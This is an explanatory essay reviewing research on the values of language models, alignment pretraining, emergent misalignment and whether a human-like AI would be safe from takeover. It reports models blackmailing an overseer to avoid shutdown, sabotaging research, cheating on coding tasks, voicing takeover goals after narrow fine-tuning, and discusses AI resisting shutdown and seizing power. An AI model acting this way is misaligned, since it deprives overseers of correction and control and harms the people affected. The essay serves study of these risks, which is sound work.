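Most people ask assistants for help with everyday matters, not to judge whose lives matter more. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values Anthropic's Claude expressed in such conversations. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's responses required judgement as well as facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude itself read the conversations and named the values in each. For example, a response suggesting that a frustrated employee reshape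 her own job could be labelled "personal agency". People who checked a sample of the labels accepted 98.8% of them.

The method found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These are the virtues of a good consultant, which fits the evidence that the Assistant persona is close to consultants and analysts. Users' values varied more. The one they stated most often, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8% of the conversations.

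Claude supported users' values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%. It was especially likely to support users who expressed values like "community building" and to resist those who expressed "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". When users valued deception, it tended to be honest and try to prevent harm. Claude very rarely expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", and some of those cases may have been jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its training.

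Huang and colleagues present this as a sign of prosociality. Many of the values match Anthropic's aim of making Claude helpful, honest and harmless, which is good evidence that post-training worked roughly as intended. But Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own responses, and most of the conversations came from a model that newer ones have since replaced.

Helpfulness to the user is weaker evidence of concern for people outside the conversation. In 20.1% of the conversations where Claude supported values the user had expressed, it repeated those values back. An assistant can help a landlord write a clear, professional and thorough letter to a tenant without considering the tenant at all. This kind of helpfulness is a little like loyalty to a group made up of the assistant and the user. The refusals are better evidence because they sometimes protect people outside the conversation.

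Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a less flattering result in *Growth First, Care Second?*. They collected 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. A typical dilemma was whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. They used GPT-4o to identify the main value behind each option, then grouped these values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each choose between the two options.

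The score for a category i is the average of its results against the other three, j, k and l:

R_i = (R_ij + R_ik + R_il) / 3

where R_ij is the share of dilemmas between i and j in which the model picked the option that stood for i. A score above 0.5 means that the category wins more often than it loses. Benevolence and connection came last for all three models, and exploration and growth beat it significantly in almost every forum. Reversing the order of the options changed only about 7.5% of the choices, so the result doesn't come from a habit of picking the first one.

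Chen and colleagues measured what assistants advise when they have to choose, but did not compare those choices with people's. Other Reddit users might have given the same advice, in which case the models would be imitating a preference that is common at least among people who write on advice forums. If it did not have to choose, an assistant might normally describe both options and ask what the person wants. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents and found that most models clustered in a narrow range of values unlike that of any country, so it is unsurprising that three models from different companies agree.

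A low score for benevolence and connection also doesn't mean that the models are uncaring. The category includes "perseverance in love" and loyalty in relationships, so advising a woman to leave a partner who belittles her counts as choosing another value over benevolence, even though it may well be the kinder advice. Most of these dilemmas concern partners, friends and colleagues, so neither a high nor a low score shows whether a model is benevolent toward strangers.

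## What changing the training data does to a model's values

A model whose answers resemble those of Dutch people may have learned them from its corpus, from the people who rated its answers, or from both. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing what a model trains on and checking whether its behaviour changes. Few have done this from the start of pretraining, because it is expensive. The most thorough experiment varied what the corpus contained about AI, not about people.

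### Text about AI in the corpus

The web contains much writing about AI, including many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and an assistant may come to resemble those machines. For example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning for it, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal.

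Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI has this effect. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a final stage called midtraining. The corpora differed only in their text about AI.

The researchers trained one model on the ordinary corpus and another on a corpus with text about AI removed. To find that text, they used a deliberately broad list of words, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The list flagged any page that named Skynet or OpenAI, and any page that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". One flagged document was a local report on a public meeting about military ethics. Text that shows AI behaving badly must therefore make up much less than 9.3% of the corpus.

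Two more models trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% extra documents written by AI models. In one set of documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation behaved well, and in the other it behaved badly. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI had not chosen the alternative.

### The misalignment score

Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt (four wordings, each with the options in both orders).

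The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each set. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The last column of the table shows scores on the matched questions after post-training, with a prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions |
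|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AI added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

A model that answers at random scores 50%, and so does one that always picks the first option. The ordinary model's 45% therefore suggests that it barely had a preference, not that it would betray people nearly half the time. A score of 9% is a strong preference for behaving well. The models had not simply memorised answers, since the score on the unmatched questions fell just as sharply, from 40% to 6%.

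The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. Adding them throughout pretraining raised the score only to the level of chance and had no effect on the unmatched questions. Adding them at the very end had a large effect, perhaps because a model's most recent training has more influence. Removing the text about AI lowered the score by 14 points, which suggests that ordinary web writing about AI does some harm. But the filter also removed a lot of other text, so removing the stories about AI may not be what lowered the score.

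### How much survived post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained every model the same way, first on about two million example conversations and then on some 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Before post-training, the ordinary model scored about 36 points higher than the model trained on good examples throughout. Afterwards the gap was 24 points with the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, and 22 points without it, so roughly two-thirds of the effect remained.

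After post-training, the model that had trained on bad examples throughout scored 21%, better than the ordinary model's 34%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become what they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it. But that does not explain why the model trained on bad examples at the end of pretraining scored 43%.

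Fuller post-training might also have made the good examples unnecessary. OLMo-2, an open model of about the same size, scored 8% with the same prompt and no special documents, slightly better than the best model in the table. It had also trained on far more text, which might explain some of the difference, but its score shows that developers can do well on this test without such documents.

Early and later accounts of the work also differ on how well the effects of post-training last. The first announcement of *Alignment Pretraining*, in December 2025, reported that further training on harmless material moved models back toward their scores from before post-training. In the later paper, the scores hardly changed after 728 million tokens of such training. The later result is fuller, but it covers only one mixture of programming and multiple-choice questions.

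### Limits of the experiment

It is easy to tell which answer a good AI is supposed to give to these questions, so a model can do well just by recognizing it. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, picked the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for tests that require carrying out a long task and resisting a real temptation. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, because each cost about $35,000.

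The effect was also narrow. A model can evidently learn that AIs don't deceive their developers without becoming much warmer in general. On a personality test, the good examples lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed broader traits such as agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences.

Two attempts to use stories both did much worse than the documents written for the test. In one, the researchers rewrote old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a happy and steadfast AI companion, and added 881 million tokens of these to midtraining. In the other, they wrote nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a made-up symbol. But when the prompt told the model to answer as that being, it scored better than the ordinary model. Good deeds in a text may thus mostly improve the character who does them. If so,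 a corpus full of kind people could teach a model to write kind characters without changing the Assistant much.

This result should be applied to human values with caution, mainly because Tice and colleagues trained models on descriptions of how AIs behave and then tested how an AI would behave. Ordinary human writing doesn't directly describe the Assistant, so whatever it teaches a model about kindness to strangers has to generalize from people to the Assistant.

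### Attempts to reproduce and extend it

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a partial replication on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained copies of the model on 230,000 of either the good or the bad documents, then used reinforcement learning to train them on mathematics, programming and reasoning. They left out safety training so it would not hide the effect of the documents.

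On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. Other tests did not show this order. When models had to carry out tasks, such as programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores were indistinguishable. One conversational test comes close to measuring benevolence because it scores models on sustained concern for human well-being in areas such as health and law. Both sets of documents improved this score, and those about bad AI improved it more. OpenAI's researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that any writing about good and bad behaviour may make the subject more salient to the model and help it learn from later training.

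Anthropic's results are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a model in a scenario where it learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail 65% of the time. They then trained it on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The rate fell to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

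Kutasov and colleagues think that older versions of Claude behaved badly here because their safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. In their view, when the model was given office emails and a threat to its existence, it continued the text as a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories do. In a related test, about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Both findings suggest that a character learned in pretraining can determine how a model behaves in situations that post-training didn't cover.

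The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's documents showed an AI choosing well or badly in a particular scenario, while Anthropic's described a whole character and its reasons. Anthropic also found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Goodwill may be easier to preserve when later training rewards it. Each company tested its own methods on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what the stories need to contain.

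Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to crews. The AI can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both rules lead to the same choice. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

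The researchers then repeated the last step after changing 164 of the examples, 2% of the total, to favour the cheapest crew. The figure fell from 90% to 13%. A similar change had the opposite effect on a model trained on documents about maximising profit, reducing how often it chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. A few demonstrations outweighed a very large amount of description, though they had the advantage of showing the exact task on which the researchers tested the model.

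In conversation, the two charter models were about equally likely to recite the charter and to say they preferred rules to profit. A survey would not have distinguished them, although one now mostly ignored the charter. Most of the evidence about which nations' values models share comes from surveys of this kind.

Models also learned rules less well from the documents than from examples. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples, the largest model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never trained on documents about the charter. They ran most conditions once, in a simple invented setting, and expect that companies have better methods.

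### What post-training changes

Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that post-training changed which Americans a model resembled. The base models seemed closest to poorer and more moderate people, though perhaps only because their answers were nearly random. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The newest post-trained model also gave a much narrower range of answers. Its expressed approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, far higher than in any large group of Americans.

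*Value Drifts* (Bhatia et al., 2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on value-laden questions through each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on example conversations generally set these positions, and later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed them much. The people who write the example conversations therefore have a lot of influence over a model's values, though much cultural content has already been lost by that stage.

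The narrowing follows from the way models usually learn from ratings. The training rewards answers that raters like but penalises the model for moving far from where it started. If p₀(y) is the probability the model first gave to an answer y, and r(y) is the reward for it, the best compromise is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model at first supports taking in refugees in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%. If the reward for supporting them is higher by just 0.2, and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e², or 7.4. The model then supports taking in refugees 92% of the time. If the raters lean equally slightly the other way, the figure drops to 17%.

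A mild preference among a few raters can therefore outweigh the balance of opinion in the whole corpus and reduce a divided population of personas to something close to a single one. This can happen even if the raters have no political views. According to *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, and this alone pushes a model toward its most typical answers. Whether this narrowing is good for humanity depends on whether the remaining persona cares about strangers.

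The content of the example conversations matters, as well as the behaviour they reinforce. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to do something unethical, in situations much like those in the test. This cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a tenth as much text, in which the AI advised users on their dilemmas instead of facing one itself, worked equally well. The model seems to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

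### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can carry over in the same way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants to write code with hidden security flaws, and found that the models also began to talk about harming people or taking over the world, although the training examples contained nothing about either. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports the same effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1. The researchers trained some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then gave the models prompts designed to provoke abuse or dangerous advice, and rated the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. The average rose from 0.07 to 0.71 for the trivia models and to 0.39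 for the code models. The researchers counted only the worst of every ten answers, so these averages are higher than they would be if every answer counted.

On the persona selection account, the training changes the model's estimate of who the Assistant is. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. If a malicious programmer is fifty times as likely to slip a security flaw into someone's code, one example of this cuts the odds to about 2 to 1. After a second example, the Assistant is about 25 times as likely to be malicious as careful. The model had already learned the malicious character, including its opinions on many subjects other than code. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers rather than calculating these odds, but the result may be similar.

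This explains why a model does not become broadly malicious when the user in each training example asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security. The model learns to write the same code, but a careful programmer would also write it on request, so the example is no longer evidence of bad character. Research on models' internal activity also supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that was strongest on text about morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the model's answers malicious, and suppressing it in a misaligned model improved its answers.

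Another reading is that narrow training merely damages the model's safety training, so that it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues' results count against this. They fine-tuned all four of their main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport. The model pretrained on good AI became broadly misaligned like the rest, although its base version had been well behaved. Large amounts of harmless training, by contrast, did not make any of the models much worse. A defender of this reading could reply that the good documents covered only dramatic situations, and left nothing wholesome to fall back on when someone asked how to make a quick buck. (One of the fine-tuned models suggested selling drugs.)

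The model may also learn a simple rule such as "give a bad answer", with no character involved. A rule like this covers every subject, so it needs no exceptions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that a general tendency to give harmful advice was easier for a model to learn, and more stable, than one limited to medicine.

Vaugrante and colleagues' models also rated themselves as more harmful after the bad training. These ratings might not reflect self-knowledge, because a model that has learned to answer every question wrongly will also give the wrong answer when asked whether it is good or evil. The trivia models, which were trained on wrong answers, chose the harmful option 92% of the time when asked about their intentions, compared with 19% for the code models. A habit of answering wrongly is a weaker explanation for the code models, because their training contained no questions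 about facts, yet they too rated themselves as clearly worse than the original models did.

The readings can be combined, since acting like a villain may be the easiest general rule to learn for a model trained on millions of stories. The persona account seems the best supported, mainly because of what happens when the user asks for the insecure code. If it is right, a model can still take on the bad characters in its training data after post-training, however rare those characters are.

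Retraining on correct answers or secure code undid part of the damage. Here too, the models' descriptions of themselves recovered more than their behavior did. The trivia models' harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changed how the corpus depicts people. Hu and colleagues came closest when they trained models on partisan tweets, but they did so after pretraining, with small models, and measured hostility between two American parties. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) varied a value more directly by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents about compassion for animals, though that is fairly different from concern for foreigners.

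Researchers could test the effect of training data directly by pretraining several models on corpora of the same size and subject matter that differ in one human trait. One pair might differ in how much of the text comes from hostile commenters, another in the share of fiction, and another in whether the writers come from countries whose people favour their compatriots strongly or weakly. The researchers would give all the models the same post-training and test them before and after it. Some tests could be borrowed from studies of people, such as asking each model to divide $1,000 between a compatriot of the user and a foreigner. The tests should also include tasks in which the model's decisions affect people outside the conversation.

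The hard part would be keeping the subject matter the same. Replacing Indian text with Ethiopian text changes the languages, the religions and the news as well as the attitudes to strangers. Researchers could instead make two versions of each document. One version of a report on a flood abroad might dwell on the victims, and the other on the price of imported rice. An AI would have to do most of the rewriting, which would put its own habits into both corpora. Training six models of the size Tice and colleagues used would cost about $210,000 at the price they give.

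## Whether resembling the typical human would make an AI safe for humanity

The hope that a human-like AI would be safe for humanity rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The AI's values are close to those of a typical human in its training data.
2. That human is benevolent toward people in general.
3. The benevolence survives great power and the absence of anyone who could stop its holder.
4. It still covers humans when the agent may not count itself as one of them.

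All four steps have to hold, so the conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is fairly likely. For example, if each step had a 70% chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones held, the chance that all four hold would be about 24%. This isn't an estimate of the danger, because an AI could be safe for other reasons, such as people still being able to correct it.

Of the four steps, the typical human's benevolence has the best direct evidence. In the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, people favoured their compatriots but still gave foreigners' welfare a good deal of weight. The other three steps are more doubtful.

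### Whether the values would be human at all

A model trained on human text has access to human values but may not adopt them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who had children but produced people who use contraception. They expect training to leave AIs with a mix of strange drives that earn high rewards during training but lead to different results once the AI is powerful.

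Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, questioned the comparison between natural selection and AI training in a talk in December 2025. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't make them want it. A language model has already learned concepts such as goodness by the time post-training starts, so post-training can build motives out of them. Carlsmith adds that it hasn't been very hard to get reasonable assistants this way. He thinks people who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in 2023 should become less worried when later assistants behave well.

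Carlsmith still finds alien motives plausible. When one OpenAI model was considering whether to cheat on a task, its private reasoning kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions", which is not how a person tempted to cheat thinks. But strange wording is weak evidence of strange goals, and he notes that no model had yet reasoned that its values were alien and that it should therefore take over.

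Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that imitating people makes today's models less ruthless, but doubts that this will last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues that an AI has only two practical ways to do something as hard as running an innovative company for years. It can copy what skilled people do, which he thinks is where language models get nearly all their abilities, or it can search for whatever actions lead to an outcome it wants. In his view, an AI that searches this way is ruthless by default. Given the goal of making someone happy, it might drug them by force. If its developers penalise lying, it may only learn not to get caught.

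Byrnes thinks that only this kind of search can take an AI far beyond its human training data, so any superintelligence will depend on it. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity started without textbooks and invented writing, science and industry. To do the same, the models would need a way to select which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that the selection would have to depend on the ideas' consequences. Over the centuries, what the models learned this way would dilute what they had learned from human text.

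A commenter on the post objected that people also judge ideas by their consequences, yet social instincts keep most people from being ruthless. The commenter suggested that an AI that imitated people well enough might copy both their inventiveness and their restraint. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate how Joe changed in between, at least not well enough to learn a completely different subject.

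The commenter is right that one mind can combine kindness with the pursuit of goals, since most human minds do. But this doesn't show that developers know how to build such a mind, and a study by Baines and colleagues gives some support to Byrnes's worry about dilution. In that study, a few contrary examples made a model mostly ignore a rule it had learned from a huge set of documents. The more a developer trains a model on results, the less its resemblance to people after pretraining may reveal about the finished system.

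### What people do with power

If an AI had the values of a typical person, its kindness might depend partly on what it was able to do, as experiments suggest people's kindness does. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split money with another, who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of over a hundred experiments with the game found that people gave away 28% of the money on average, and that 36% of them gave nothing. The economist John List reported in 2007 that about 70% of players gave something in his standard version of the game. When he also let them take up to $5 from the other player, only about 10% gave anything.

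In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders raise their own pay by choosing options that cost their group more than the leader gained. Leaders given more power, meaning more followers and more options, did this more often. The more honest leaders behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

Power doesn't affect everyone the same way, though. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral was a small part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was a large part. These experiments were all brief, with small stakes. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the most famous demonstration of how power corrupts, is poor evidence because the organisers coached the guards to be harsh.

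Historical cases involve much higher stakes but have no control groups. The reign of King Leopold II of Belgium comes closest to a natural experiment, as the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has argued. In Belgium, Leopold shared power with an elected parliament, and the country extended the vote and restricted child labour during his reign. In the Congo, which he ruled as his personal property from 1885 to 1908, his agents forced people to collect rubber, took hostages, and killed or mutilated those who resisted. Historians think the population may have fallen by millions, although the figures are very uncertain.

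Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his character can't explain why his rule differed between them. He faced fewer checks in the Congo, and his subjects there were foreigners whom many Europeans considered inferior. The case doesn't show which mattered more. A powerful AI might also face few checks and see the people under its power as foreign and inferior.

Some people give up power, as George Washington did when he resigned his command after winning the Revolutionary War and again when he left the presidency voluntarily. But he also kept people enslaved until he died. A model that learned restraint from him might respect the rights only of people it considered fellow citizens.

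Even absolute rulers have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can desert or rebel. An AI that could run factories and armies without people wouldn't have this constraint, so history may lead us to underestimate what happens when all checks disappear.

### The average and the one in control

The person who ends up with great power is also unlikely to be typical. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note for the think tank Forethought, first compares the average human with the average AI. Davidson expects the AI to be better by human standards, because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward kindness and can monitor a model much more closely than society monitors people.

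He then compares only the humans and AIs that would seize power. A person who did so would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, while the training of an AI that did so would have failed in at least one important way.

This can reverse the comparison. If goodness V is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average among those below a cut-off t is

E[V | V < t] = μ − σ φ(α) / Φ(α), where α = (t − μ) / σ

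Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of α. Suppose humans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AIs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 because we are so uncertain what they will want. If everyone below −2 seizes power, 2% of humans do so, with an average of −2.4, and 16% of AIs do so, with an average of −3.6. The AIs that seize power are therefore worse on average than the humans who do, even though AIs overall are better on average than humans.

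Davidson draws a graph with this result but then argues that a cut-off on goodness is the wrong model. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their willingness to cooperate and respect the law than on what they would do with the world afterwards. Suppose the same shares of humans and AIs seize power because they lack this restraint, and that restraint correlates with goodness at only 0.3. The AIs that take over then average −0.4 on goodness and the humans −0.7, so the AIs are better again. They become worse than the humans once the correlation exceeds about 0.45. Nobody has measured this correlation for AIs, so we don't know which group would be worse.

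Davidson also thinks that even a callous human might behave better once secure, because a ruler with advanced technology and abundant resources has less to gain from mistreating people. But humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI with alien values. He leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. His main reservation is that future models may get most of their later training from automated tasks, which reward steady progress and efficient use of resources more than kindness. Such an AI might waste much of the future on things of no value to people.

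Resembling humans would make an AI less likely to have bizarre goals, but if Davidson is right about cruelty, it could also make the AI want revenge. An AI that wanted people to suffer could be worse than one that didn't care about them.

The variation among people also matters within a single model, because the model can simulate both kind and ruthless personas. If each of 1,000 AI agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping into a ruthless persona, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Copies of a model aren't independent, so they may all behave well or all fail together. Societies survive having some ruthless members because everyone else can usually restrain them, but they can't restrain one who controls everything.

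A persona that tries to take control is probably more ambitious and less scrupulous than average, since one that is content to help with homework never tries. Training can also bring out a bad persona unintentionally, as happened in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The average persona in the corpus is therefore a poor guide to the one that would matter most.

### How little kindness might be enough

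Humanity could survive under an AI much less kind than a typical person, because sparing humans would take only a tiny share of a very powerful AI's resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would still destroy them, for example by using the sunlight that keeps the Earth warm. But the Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI willing to leave humans a billionth of that output could leave their daylight alone. A trillionth wouldn't be enough for that, but would still be about 20 times as much energy as humanity uses today.

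Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued with Soares about how likely such slight kindness is. Christiano pointed out that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even those with no power over them, and he thought people would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to this. He saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would care a million times less, since humans are the only example of intelligent minds we have, and models learn from humans and are rewarded for seeming kind. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because wars or competition between AIs could kill people an AI would rather spare.

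Soares replied that an AI could care about a weaker being's preferences in many ways, most of which would turn out badly for humans. It might grant people wishes that ruined them, or change them into something it liked better. He suspected that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Christiano answered that when people try to help someone who clearly hates the help, they usually try something else. Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep humans around and alter them instead of killing them.

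Christiano has the better argument if the AI resembles people. The typical human's concern for strangers is far greater than a billionth, so even a badly distorted copy might keep enough of it. But a little kindness doesn't help much if other desires outweigh it. People have officially protected about a sixth of the world's land, partly for the sake of wild animals, but they also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens. An AI that treated people the way people treat chickens might not drive them extinct, but few people would want to live that way.

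### Whether the AI would count humans as its own

People tend to care less about beings who are less like them, and an AI may regard humans as a different kind of being. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* that AI agents could treat other AIs as their own group and humans as outsiders. An AI could therefore closely resemble a typical person, including in loyalty to its own group, and be dangerous to humanity because of that resemblance.

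Wang and colleagues put 64 agents into two groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. When everyone was an AI, the agents favoured their own group, although the groups were arbitrary. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, this favouritism disappeared. It could return when the agents weren't sure that the others were human.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents learned group bias from human text, and that a separate norm about treating humans well limits that bias. The agents' choices don't prove this explanation. But if it is right, humans would be least protected when an AI can't tell whom it is dealing with, as often happens online.

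Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, studied whose answers models accept. They asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The table shows how often the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% |
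| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own, arbitrary colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

The models trusted AIs more than unlabelled participants, but they didn't clearly trust humans less, since the difference between 11.8% and 13.3% could be due to chance. This may be because post-training teaches models to defer to people, or because the models assumed that the unlabelled participants were human. Most of the group differences faded when the models reasoned before answering. Believing someone is also different from caring about them, so these results are only indirect evidence about benevolence.

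Outside such experiments, AI agents can also form a group identity that doesn't include humans. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of this year's attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and came under strong pressure to conform to the group's norms. This doesn't show that they felt any hostility toward people. But an AI that turned on humans out of loyalty to other AIs would be acting on a motive familiar in humans.

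If an AI treated outsiders as a typical person does, humans' welfare would depend largely on which outsiders it likened them to. They might do fairly well if it treated them like foreigners, at least in peacetime, but not if it treated them like chickens. No experiment has shown which comparison is closer.

Some people hope that AIs will see humans as their parents. *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers this quite unlikely. Most mammals and birds care for their young, but in only a few species do the young later care for their parents, and AIs don't share the evolutionary history that led humans to do so. This is a good reason not to expect AIs to develop this kind of care on their own. The objection is weaker if a model can learn it from human text, which contains many descriptions of people looking after their parents. Even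 then, the model would have to extend that care from parents to humans in general.

### Whether an AI needs unchecked power

These doubts matter most if an AI ends up answering to nobody, and Carlsmith rejects that as the goal. He says he wouldn't feel great about a human as an all-powerful dictator either. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions safely and help people handle later, more powerful systems, rather than look for an AI with perfect values. Such an AI could refuse to take part in something terrible, like a conscientious objector, without resisting attempts to retrain it or shut it down.

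This is a lower standard than being fit to rule the world. An image classifier may mistake a doctored photo of a gorilla for a school bus and still work well on most new pictures. Similarly, an AI with some odd motives might behave acceptably in the situations that matter. There is an argument that small flaws in a dictator's values would be disastrous, but Carlsmith says he knows of no good comparable argument that small flaws in an AI's motives would make it resist correction.

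An audience member said that some people think a superintelligence would inevitably become a dictator. Carlsmith answered that this view assumes nobody can build a safe superintelligence that doesn't take over. But he accepts that an AI tenaciously pursuing a long-term goal would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Developers would have to solve this problem, and he doesn't claim that anyone has.

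Resembling a typical human may not help make an AI safe. As Carlsmith notes, people don't let others shut them down, and they don't much like being brainwashed. Developers test their models in fake emergencies, rewrite their values and replace them with newer versions. A model with a human-like persona might react to this as a person would. An AI that calmly accepted retraining and shutdown would be safer partly because it differed from a typical human in that respect.
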